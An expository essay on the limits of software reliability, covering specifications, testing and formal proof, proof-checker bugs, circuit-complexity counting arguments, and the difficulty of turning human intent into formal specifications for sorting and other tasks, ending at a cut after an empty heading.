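# How specification, human understanding and computation limit what software can reliably do

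## Programs, specifications and what counts as correct

Software reliability is the extent to which programs do what people want whenever people use them. Three things limit it: whether people can state the behaviour they want, whether a person or an automatic process can find logic that produces it, and whether a computer can run and check that logic in the time available. These limits apply both to programs that people write line by line and to AI systems that learn their behaviour through training, though they take effect at different points.

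A program is a fixed text of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. A route planner takes two addresses and returns directions, and a payroll program takes hours and rates of pay and returns the amounts to pay. The set of all inputs a program may receive is its input space, which is usually far larger than the text. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) urged programmers to think of their work as "designing a large class of computations", even though they write only the text and the machine carries out the computations.

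Even a simple device can have a vast number of possible inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each integer has 2²⁷ possible values, about 134 million, so the circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

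### Specifications

Suppose a program receives the number 7 and returns 49. That is correct if the program is meant to square a number and wrong if it is meant to multiply by eight. Running it again won't settle which was intended, because each run shows only what the program does. Judging whether the output is correct requires a specification, which states what a program should do, separately from how it does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the question of whether a device works is moot without a specification, because a physical object cannot set its own standard of correctness. The entry quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke on machines whose wires melt or gears slip. If the designer intended to make use of the melting, the machine is working correctly even if it looks broken to everyone else.

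A specification differs in this respect from a scientific theory. When a theory and the world disagree, scientists revise the theory. When a computer fails to meet its specification, the buyer expects a computer that does meet it and would not be content with a new specification. (People do revise specifications, of course, when a client changes her mind or the thing turns out to be impossible or too expensive to build.)

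A program can also meet its specification without satisfying the person who asked for the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app that should filter out annoying calls from call centres. Its specification might require a blacklist of numbers, an update every so many days, and a check of each incoming call against the list. An app that does all of this is correct, but it can still let through an annoying call from a call centre that changed its number yesterday. Specifications range from ordinary English, like this one, to formal specifications, written in a language with exact meaning so that a machine can check a program against them.

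Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, define the problem as determining whether a software system S satisfies a specification H. They deliberately exclude anything the program does beyond H. If H does not forbid back doors, a program that satisfies H has no error in this sense, even if it contains a back door for intruders.

### Testing and proof

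Verification means showing that a program meets its specification. In ordinary software engineering, most verification is testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. Testing can establish that a program meets its specification if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. For example, a function that takes a single byte has only 256 possible inputs. The online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out this exception to the general rule in its title.

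Few useful programs are that small. The number of possible paths through the code is also a problem, since every two-way branch ("if this, do that") can double it. Symons and Horner give the example of a 1,000-line program, very short by present standards, with a branch every ten lines. Its 100 branches allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Random sampling is of limited help because errors cluster around particular inputs, such as the empty list, the leap day or the largest number the machine can hold, and a sample can miss a whole cluster. Testing can therefore show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as Dijkstra famously remarked.

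Formal verification replaces test runs with a proof that covers every input the specification permits. A specification may restrict the inputs, so a program that divides can assume that the divisor is not zero. Writing such a proof requires looking inside the program. One of Dijkstra's examples is the instruction "if x is less than 0, replace x by −x", which should yield the absolute value of x, the number without its minus sign. A tester could try numbers forever, but a proof needs only two cases, because every whole number is either negative or not. If x is negative, the instruction flips the sign, and −x is the absolute value. Otherwise the instruction leaves x alone, and x already is the absolute value.

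Proofs about real programs are very long and mostly tedious, and people make mistakes in them. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks each step against a fixed set of axioms and rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Lean, a widely used system of this kind. Most of Lean is elaborate machinery that helps people construct proofs. Nobody has to trust that machinery, because a small core, the kernel, checks the finished proofs and rejects any that are invalid.

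So nobody has to trust the proof's author, or even read the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel* (2026) reports a 102-day project that used AI agents to verify the core of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The program has 6,657 lines and the proof has about 1.6 million, which nobody had to inspect because a checker called Rocq checked them.

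People do have to read the statement at the top. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement impossible to prove. If a mistake made the statement easier to prove than intended, the checker would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

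A checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the invalid proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of a second, independently written checker through an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Lean has since acquired a checker called con-leche that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that November, people turned to con-leche to check it, as the checker's creator, Breitner (2026), recounts in *Riemann con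 leche*. Several separately developed checkers are now available for any one proof, so a checked result seems more likely to mislead because its statement is wrong than because a checker has a bug.

### Learned systems

In the programs described so far, a person wrote the rules. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. A programmer can make a spam filter by hand by writing rules about suspicious words and senders. To train one instead, she collects messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, sets up a general-purpose calculation with many parameters, and runs a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The score that this procedure raises or lowers, which here measures how closely the outputs match the labels, is called the objective. Today's chatbots are learned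 systems with billions of parameters or more.

Like any other program, a trained model has inputs and outputs, and it makes sense to ask whether it does what it should. But nobody wrote a specification for it, so the training objective and examples stand in for one. Its rules, if they can be called rules, are spread across its parameters, where nobody can read them the way a programmer reads "if x is less than 0".

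### Three tasks

Sorting a list satisfies all three conditions. The specification requires that each item in the output be no greater than the next, and that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as before. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Programmers have known good sorting methods for decades. A list of 20 different names can be in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and one short program handles them all. Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a minute. People have also proved sorting programs correct for lists of every length.

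Perfect chess is just as easy to state: from any position, choose a move that secures the best result the player can force against every possible reply. A short program could try every move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every game, then work backwards. But it would take far too long to run. Shannon (1950) estimated the time in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and Hsu (2025) sets out the calculation in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs. That makes 10¹²⁰ lines of play. At one line per microsecond, Shannon put the wait for the first move at over 10⁹⁰ years, though the division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶.

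Many of those lines pass through the same positions, so a table of positions would be smaller. Tromp estimated the number of positions in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by drawing two million random positions and determining whether a legal game could reach each one. A machine that processed a billion positions a second would still need about 10²⁸ years. This doesn't rule out a shortcut. In Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, a player can find the winning move immediately with simple arithmetic on binary numbers. Nobody has found a similar method for chess. Programs that beat world champions play extremely well, but that is a looser specification than perfect play, and nobody can certify that their moves are perfect outside endgames with very few pieces.

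A good summary is hard to specify, even though a language model can summarise a long document in seconds. A limit of 200 words is easy to state, but the first 200 words of the document satisfy it. Accuracy is harder to define, and what a summary should contain depends on who is reading it and why. An engineer and a lawyer need different summaries of the same accident report, and two quite different summaries may serve the engineer equally well. People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one, which is why training worked better than hand-written rules had. But they cannot write down their test in a form that a proof checker could use.

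### Average and worst-case reliability

Reliability can be measured as the share of cases a program handles correctly, but the result depends on how the cases are counted. Average reliability weights each input by how often it comes up in use. Worst-case reliability considers only the least favourable permitted input, so a program that fails on any permitted input is unreliable by this measure. A calendar program that fails only on 29 February is right on 1,460 days out of 1,461, an average of 99.93%, but on the remaining day it is wrong for every user at once. Average reliability offers no assurance when an adversary can choose the input.

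Testing can estimate a program's average failure rate. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation requires no assumption about where in the program the errors lie, but future use must resemble the sample and the program must stay unchanged. Symons and Horner doubt that conventional statistics can be relied on for software in general, partly because extending a program, even unintentionally, can change the pattern of its errors. Their warning is fair for programs under constant revision, but it has less force for a fixed program in steady use.

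A summariser can only be judged on its average performance, because people can grade a sample of summaries, but proving a claim about every possible document would require a specification. Dijkstra thought the average was the wrong thing to ask for in a multiplier. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of its 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications in its working life, but its users still wanted all of them to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would need. They also wanted to think about "the product" of two numbers without worrying about which numbers, and that requires a circuit that works for all of them.

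The same reasoning applies even more strongly to large programs because they have many parts. If each of N components is independently correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ. With 1,000 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, the program has about a one in 23,000 chance of being correct. For the program to be 99% likely to be correct, each component must be about 99.999% likely to be correct.

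## How a short program handles an enormous number of cases

Some components are that reliable, such as the circuit that adds whole numbers inside a processor. It has to be right for more pairs of numbers than anyone could ever list, but it needs fewer than 200 parts.

### Adding two 32-bit numbers

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and 32 bits can represent every whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of such numbers, about 18 billion billion. One way to build an adder would be to work out the answer for every pair in advance and store it in a table. At four bytes per answer, the table would take up 2⁶⁶ bytes, about 74 exabytes, enough to fill about 3.7 million 20-terabyte hard drives.

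Processors instead use a version of the method that children learn at school, adding from right to left and carrying. In binary, each column has at most three bits to add, one from each number and a carry from the column to the right. Their total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which in binary is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The right-hand digit of the total goes into the answer, and the left-hand digit is the carry into the next column.

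In binary, 6 + 7 is 0110 + 0111. The rightmost column gives 0 + 1 = 1, with nothing to carry. The next gives 1 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The last gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the answer is 1101, or 13.

Hardware carries out this rule with gates, tiny circuits that turn two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when the two differ. A column with an incoming carry uses five gates. Two XOR gates produce the answer bit, and two AND gates and an OR gate produce the carry. The rightmost column has no incoming carry and needs only two gates, so a 32-bit adder needs 2 + 31 × 5 = 157 gates. Engineers call this circuit a ripple-carry adder. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) traces the method to a book that John Napier published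 in 1617, and notes that no circuit of two-input gates can do the same addition with fewer gates.

Three bits have only eight combinations, so a person can check one column completely by hand. Mathematical induction extends that check to all 32 columns. Suppose the columns so far are right, meaning that the answer bits and the outstanding carry together represent the sum of the digits so far. The next column adds its own two bits and the carry correctly, so the result is still right after that column. The result is trivially right before the first column, so it is right after the last. Eight checks and one short argument therefore cover all 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers. The same argument works for 64-bit numbers, where the adder grows to 317 gates and the table to about 3 × 10³⁹ bytes.

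### How rare short programs are

Very few functions can be computed by a short program, as addition can. A function that takes n bits and returns yes or no, such as whether a number is prime, can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows. Each row can hold either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. There are 16 such functions for two bits, 256 for three, and over four billion for five. For 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and the number of functions has 315,653 digits.

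Shannon (1949), in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits*, used a counting argument to prove that almost all of these functions need enormous circuits. Tonon (2025), in *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity*, presents the argument in terms of description length. A circuit can be described by listing each gate's type and the two wires that feed it. There are 16 types of two-input gate, so the type takes 4 bits. Each wire comes from one of the n inputs or one of the s gates, so naming it takes log₂(s + n) bits. The whole circuit takes about s(4 + 2 log₂(s + n)) bits.

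A circuit with 20 inputs and 30,000 gates can be described in about 1.01 million bits. Giving every 20-input function its own description would take 1,048,576 bits per description, so circuits of this size can compute fewer than one in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ of these functions. Almost every 20-input function therefore needs more than 30,000 gates.

Almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, as Umans derives in *Circuit Lower Bounds*. *Separating Circuits* (2021) also cites Lupanov's 1958 theorem that every function has a circuit of about that size, so a typical function needs about as many gates as the hardest one. Tonon describes the best circuit for a typical function as an optimised lookup table, since describing the circuit takes nearly as many bits as the table. A typical yes/no function of 64 bits needs around 3 × 10¹⁷ gates. The 32-bit adder uses 157 gates to compute 33 functions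 of 64 bits, one for each digit of the answer, including a possible final carry.

Most tables have no program much shorter than themselves, even if the program can use loops, which circuits of this kind lack. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints the string. There are 2ᴺ tables of N bits but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than N − c bits, and each program prints at most one table. So fewer than one table in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. The table of a 20-input function fills 128 kilobytes, and fewer than one such table in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ has a program that saves even one kilobyte. The same limit applies whether a person or a training procedure produced the program, and a learned system's parameters count towards its length.

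These counts show that nearly all functions are hard, but they don't identify a specific hard one. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) put the best proven minimum for any explicitly described function of n inputs at barely above 3n gates. For 20 inputs that is about 60 gates, while nearly all functions with that many inputs need over 30,000. So failing to find a short program for a task is only weak evidence that none exists.

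### Why there is so much useful software

People usually want functions that follow the same rules in case after case, such as adding, sorting and finding routes, rather than functions picked at random. Many of these tasks also break into parts, and *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* calculates how much this helps in a simple case. Suppose a 20-input function is the AND of two smaller functions that take ten inputs each. By Shannon's estimate, the two smaller functions and the AND need about 206 gates in total, compared with about 52,000 for a typical 20-input function. Shannon observed that most functions do not split up like this.

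A task that can be stated exactly is also guaranteed some regularity. If a machine can test any proposed output against a short specification, then a short program can do the task by trying every possible output until one passes. The task is therefore simple in Kolmogorov's sense, although the program may be far too slow to use, as it is for perfect chess. A task that nobody can state exactly may have no short program.

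Some people have argued that no program could converse as a person does. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a giant lookup table to show what such an argument would have to establish. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Aaronson makes the generous assumption that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them reached a verdict on the other. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next.

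Nearly all of this table would be gibberish, and the table would not fit in the observable universe. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 letters and spaces, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But the table is finite, so a program that passes the test exists in principle. Anyone who thinks machines cannot pass has to argue that every such program would be too large, too slow or too hard to find.

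The physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding goes beyond computation, had responded to this problem by arguing that a table of this kind could be right only by luck, and that we would have no way to tell which table to trust. Aaronson objects that this replaces the test of behaviour with unstated criteria about what goes on inside the machine. He suggests it would be more coherent to conjecture that the resources needed to pass must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program could do much better than the table. He saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and language models are now strong evidence against it, because they hold long conversations and even a model with a trillion parameters takes up only a few terabytes. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that a compact program might exist but take an infeasible amount of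 computation to find. That also looks doubtful, at least for ordinary conversation, because training has found programs that are good at it.

In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces Chinese with addition. A man who cannot add has to sum twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. Listing every sum would take 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any book that fits in the room has to contain a method for adding, and a man who has memorised that method has learned to add.

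Aaronson finds this kind of reply interesting but declines to say whether compactness amounts to understanding. To assess reliability, we need only the weaker conclusion that a program much smaller than the equivalent lookup table must exploit regularities in the task. Those regularities may be the wrong ones, or may hold only for the cases someone has tried. Neural networks contain both general rules and memorised cases, and a conversation alone won't reveal which produced an answer.

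### Errors and testing

When the same few gates handle every case, one mistake in them affects many cases. If the designer forgot to connect the incoming carry to a column in the middle of the adder, nearly half of all pairs would get the wrong sum. A wrong entry in the table of sums would affect only one pair out of 18 billion billion.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, draws a similar contrast between a disk and the programs on it. The parts of a disk are nearly independent, so a manufacturer can test a sample of them and guarantee the rest. Testing a sample can't give the same guarantee for a program, because its parts depend on one another. Each state can lead to many others, and an error in one place can spread a long way. Cherniak thinks this difference in structure is the main reason hardware fails so much less often than software.

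Some errors affect billions of cases and still stay hidden. Waiting for a carry to ripple through every column of a 32-bit adder is slow, so some adders work out each carry directly, with separate logic for each distance it might travel. If the designer leaves out the logic for a carry that travels from the first column to the last, the adder will return 0 for 2,147,483,647 + 1 and be wrong for about 4.3 billion pairs of numbers in total. Only one in 4.3 billion possible pairs is affected, so a million random tests would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding the fault.

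With enough money, one could test a 32-bit adder on every pair of inputs. A thousand machines, each testing ten billion pairs a second, would finish in about three weeks. The same machines would need about 10¹⁸ years to test a 64-bit adder. Dijkstra faced the same problem with his university's multiplier. Testers who treated it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, could miss whole classes of critical multiplications. He concluded that confidence in the multiplier had to come from its internal structure.

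Two programs can behave identically on every input while only one has a structure that lets people show it is correct. Dijkstra thought programmers had a duty to provide that structure as well as the behaviour. He listed three mental aids for reasoning about programs, and the proof about the adder uses all of them. Enumeration covers the eight combinations of bits in a column. Induction extends the result from one column to any number, and it was the only way Dijkstra knew to reason about loops. Abstraction lets us treat each column as something that adds three bits, without thinking about its gates again.

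Even so, he admitted that the "pomp and length" of his proof for a very simple search loop infuriated him. He suggested that programmers treat familiar patterns as theorems, which they could prove once and then rely on, instead of writing such a proof for every loop.

### Targets with many exceptions

Some tasks, such as working with dates and times, are partly regular. The rule for leap years fits in a sentence and covers every year, but governments set time zones, so programs that handle them need long tables of places and dates, which must be updated when a government changes its rules.

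Arbitrary exceptions quickly make a program longer. Suppose an adder had to give arbitrary wrong answers for 1,000 arbitrary pairs of numbers. Recording those pairs and answers would take about 11 kilobytes even with the best encoding, while a description of the adder's wiring takes about 400 bytes, so a few dozen exceptions take more space than the rule. Pippenger (1975), in *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks*, studied related questions for circuits, including how much smaller a circuit can be if some entries in its table are allowed to be wrong. Tolerating errors is one way to keep a program short, so a short program that seems to handle a messy task may be getting some cases wrong.

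Cherniak's article roughly estimates what a program for the entire human mind would have to contain. He allowed 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 goals, and 600,000 patterns for perception and movement. Most of the remaining items are personal memories. A life of 70 years has about 36 million minutes, including sleep, and if a person learns something new every waking minute and forgets nine-tenths of it, over two million memories remain. That brings the total to about three million items. Allowing for error, Cherniak put the figure between one and ten million, with perhaps dozens of pages of text for each item. He expected most of the program to be a "kludge", a patchwork of special-purpose procedures with no elegant underlying theory.

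Cherniak gave several reasons why such a program would be very hard to verify. One was that a proof about a huge program would be as unmanageable as the program itself. He cited the engineer David Parnas, who had seen correctness proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. This reason is much weaker now that proof checkers exist, since nobody had to read the 1.6 million lines of proof for the xv6 kernel.

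Another reason, which has held up better, is that exact reasoning is often too slow, so Cherniak argued that the mind must rely on shortcuts that are quick but sometimes wrong. He imagined a computer that checks one combination of true and false beliefs in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it could not have checked every combination for 138 independent beliefs. But a shortcut that is sometimes wrong cannot satisfy a specification that demands the right answer every time. To show that the shortcut is good enough, someone has to say which cases matter and how often they arise, and a proof checker cannot help with that. For a mind, the answer depends on the whole range of human purposes.

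Cherniak limited his argument to programs with the structure of a human mind, and he left open that a simpler program might produce the same range of intelligent behaviour. He also thought that people could understand the mind's general plan and its smaller, separable parts. He noted that the genetic instructions for building a brain fit into a few tens of thousands of pages at most, far fewer than his estimate for the mind's program. A short text can produce a system that then learns an enormous number of details from experience. Learned systems similarly combine a short training program with a vast set of parameters, so a readable training program does not make the finished system readable.

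Another difficulty arises when the world does not fit the categories a program needs. Hochstein (2020), in *Software as a limited medium*, takes an example from running large websites, where engineers often ask whether a cluster (a group of servers working together) is "up". A sensible person might reply that it depends on why you want to know. A program needs a definition, so engineers choose one they hope will suit most purposes, knowing it won't suit all. They also have to choose in advance what information the program will use. A person deciding whether to alert a colleague to a fault might see from the colleague's messages that he is already dealing with it, but an alerting program won't unless someone has set it up to read those messages.

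Hochstein compares adding more categories and inputs to adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to correct their models of the planets. He concludes that wrong classifications are inevitable and that people will always have to compensate for them. His point about inputs is weaker than it was in 2020, because a language model can now read a colleague's messages and make a reasonable guess about what that colleague knows. But a program that has to act still needs categories. If it restarts any cluster that is not "up", someone has to define "up" or leave the decision to a model whose definition nobody has written down.

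## Turning an intention into a formal specification

A definition of "up" that a program can apply is a small formal specification. Programmers usually write such specifications in a form that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare set out in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q finishes.

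His example program divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, it ends with q = 3 and r = 2. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q.

Hoare called this condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. P {Q} R covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, so it never violates its postcondition. To rule this out, a programmer can add the precondition that y is greater than 0 and prove separately that the loop ends. The postcondition also refers to the final values of x and y, so a program that set y to 1 and everything else to 0 would satisfy it without dividing anything.

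### Specifying a sort

A sorted output must have no item greater than the next and must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. People sometimes forget the second condition. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, recommends property-based testing, in which a programmer states a general property and a tool tests it on thousands of random inputs. The essay's property for sorting checks only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

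The output must also contain each value as many times as the input does. Otherwise, [3, 1, 3] could come back as [1, 3]. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, from Software Foundations, combines the two conditions in one line by requiring the output to be a sorted permutation (rearrangement) of the input.

For whole numbers, that leaves exactly one correct output per list. But two different records can tie. *Stable Array.prototype.sort*, an article from the team behind V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives the example of an alphabetical list of dogs sorted by rating, in which Choco and Ghost both have a rating of 14. A stable sort keeps tied items in their original order, so Choco stays ahead of Ghost, but for years the JavaScript standard allowed either order. Some browsers used a stable method for short lists and an unstable one for long lists, so a program could pass its tests and then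 behave differently on slightly more data. Until version 70, Chrome used the unstable method for lists of more than ten items, according to *Array.prototype.sort stability*. The standard now requires a stable sort.

Stability matters when people sort twice. *What is a Sorting Function?* (Henglein, 2008) gives the example of sorting email by date and then by sender. Each sender's messages stay in date order only if the second sort is stable.

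A requirement can also be too strict. The Rust programming language's documentation warns that a sort may fail unless the comparison is a "total order". In mathematics, a total order never ranks two different items as equal. A user pointed out in the forum thread *Too severe precondition for slice::sort_by?* that this seems to rule out sorting people by age when two of them are 97. Another participant thought the wording was meant to exclude circular comparisons, as in rock, paper, scissors.

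Some values cannot be compared. Computers represent the result of 0 ÷ 0 as NaN, "not a number", which is neither less than, equal to nor greater than any number. In a bug report titled *sort*, the programmer alandonovan (2020) gave Go's sorting function a list containing several NaNs. The result began 2, 4, NaN, 1, 2, 3, 4, NaN. This is in order by the definition above, since 4 is not greater than NaN and NaN is not greater than 1. The result would be wrong if the specification required that no item be greater than any later item. The two wordings are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so a programmer could easily pick one without noticing that the choice mattered. Go's developers responded by stating more precisely what a comparison must satisfy, which amounts to a clearer precondition. Java instead defines an order that includes NaN.

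### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct behaviour and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. A postcondition that is always true is sound but useless because it rejects nothing, while one that is never true is complete but no program can meet it.

What counts as correct may be unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes code for the first reading. For the second, Lahiri offers a postcondition with two parts: every number in the result appears exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result. This postcondition rejects [1, 2, 3,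 4], but it accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] because neither part limits how often a number may appear in the result. It also accepts [4, 3, 1], which is a problem only if the user wants to keep the original order.

Experts miss such gaps too. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet an empty list always satisfies it. The specification should have required that an item be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the two versions compare as follows.

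| Proposed result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5], which is right | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4, 4, 5] | rejects | rejects |

An automatic check from Lahiri (2024), *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found this gap. The check starts from a few inputs with known correct outputs. A specification that accepts all of them counts as sound on those tests. The check then alters each output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping an item or inserting a random one. The specification's completeness score is the share of altered outputs it rejects. The common-elements specification scored 0.6 because it accepted [4] and [5]. The check doesn't need an implementation, so it can run before anyone has written the program.

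Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. It also exposed other specifications that reviewers had overrated. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, and it required only that no difference exceed the answer, so it would accept a million for most lists. Some failures came from errors in the tests. In one test, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and the specification correctly rejected it.

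Preconditions need tests as well. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, add test inputs that the precondition should reject. Their example is finding the most frequent element of a list, which makes no sense for an empty list. The task also needs a rule for ties, since both elements of [1, 2] appear once.

The scores are only as good as the tests and alterations used to compute them. A procedure that alters outputs by dropping and inserting items, but never reorders them, cannot reveal that a specification ignores order. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports such a gap in a task that filters odd numbers from a list, where the check accepted a specification that let the program shuffle the results. *MutDafny* (2025) looks for weak specifications by introducing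 faults into a verified program rather than altering its outputs. If the faulty program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. The tool's design started from 147 kinds of alteration devised for other languages, but no list of alterations covers every mistake.

### From single tests to special-purpose languages

Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from partial ones that take little effort to write to thorough ones that take much more. The simplest is a single test, such as requiring that a sorting function turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. It takes a minute to write but doesn't guarantee correct results for any other list. Property-based tests take a little more effort and cover thousands of lists, but only those the tool generates.

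A runtime check evaluates the postcondition on real data every time the program runs. It takes extra computing time and catches an error only after the program has made it, so someone has to decide how the program should respond. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) urge developers to write many more specifications that a computer can run against a program's behaviour. Developers can write these in the programming language they already use, and can generate as many tests as they like because nobody has to work out the expected answer to each one. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend first using tests to correct both the code and the specification, and attempting a proof only where people want more assurance.

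A full logical contract, in a language such as Dafny, can include conditions like "for every whole number" that no computer could check case by case. A proof then covers every permitted input and adds nothing to the program's running time. But someone has to write a contract complete enough to be worth proving, then prove that the program meets it. AI is making the proofs much easier to produce.

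In the most extreme case, the specification replaces the program. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen, in which AI agents read the prose standard for a network message format and describe the format in 3D, a domain-specific language (a small language for one kind of task). A verified compiler then turns the description into a parser, a program that reads raw data and picks out its parts. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Nobody writes these parsers by hand, so a mistake about the format can only be in the description. But experts first had to build the language and its compiler, and neither can be used to write other kinds of software, such as a payroll program.

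### Who decides whether a specification is right

A proof checker can compare a program with its specification, but it can't compare the specification with the intention, which exists only in somebody's head. The Software Foundations chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

The chapter suggests stating the specification in two ways and proving them equivalent. Its example is two definitions of "sorted", one comparing neighbouring items and the other comparing all pairs, which are equivalent for whole numbers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) automates a similar idea by having AI express a task in two very different formal languages and comparing the results. A disagreement reveals a mistake or an ambiguity, but agreement is weaker evidence because both versions may rest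 on the same misreading. For example, two programmers might both wrongly assume that removing duplicates means keeping one copy.

Prose can often be formalized in more than one way. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1-mini turn the eligibility criteria for clinical trials into formal conditions twice. The two versions agreed for 59.3% of the 91 documents that could be compared and contradicted each other outright for 26.4%. Part of the disagreement arose because Maji told the model to follow the wording closely the first time and to infer the clinical intent the second time. But a careful human reader might do either, and only the people running a trial can say which patients they meant to admit.

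Users don't have to read formal notation to answer questions about what they want. TiCoder, another system that Lahiri describes, generates several programs from one request, finds inputs on which they differ and asks the user what the output should be. If the request is to find the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" would mean that the result should not contain repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. However, it cannot ask about a case that all the candidate programs get wrong in the same way.

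Sometimes nobody has formed an intention yet. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, the verification company Galois recalls asking clients whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour. The clients reply that they don't know because they have never thought about it. Leaving such questions open can cause problems that are hard to fix later. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give the example of how GCC, a widely used compiler, treats pointers, the numbers that record where data sits in memory. One part of GCC is written on the assumption that it matters which piece of data a pointer originally came from, while another part treats pointers as plain integers. These assumptions conflict over which shortcuts the compiler may take, and changing either one now would take a lot of work.

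### What is easy to specify and what is not

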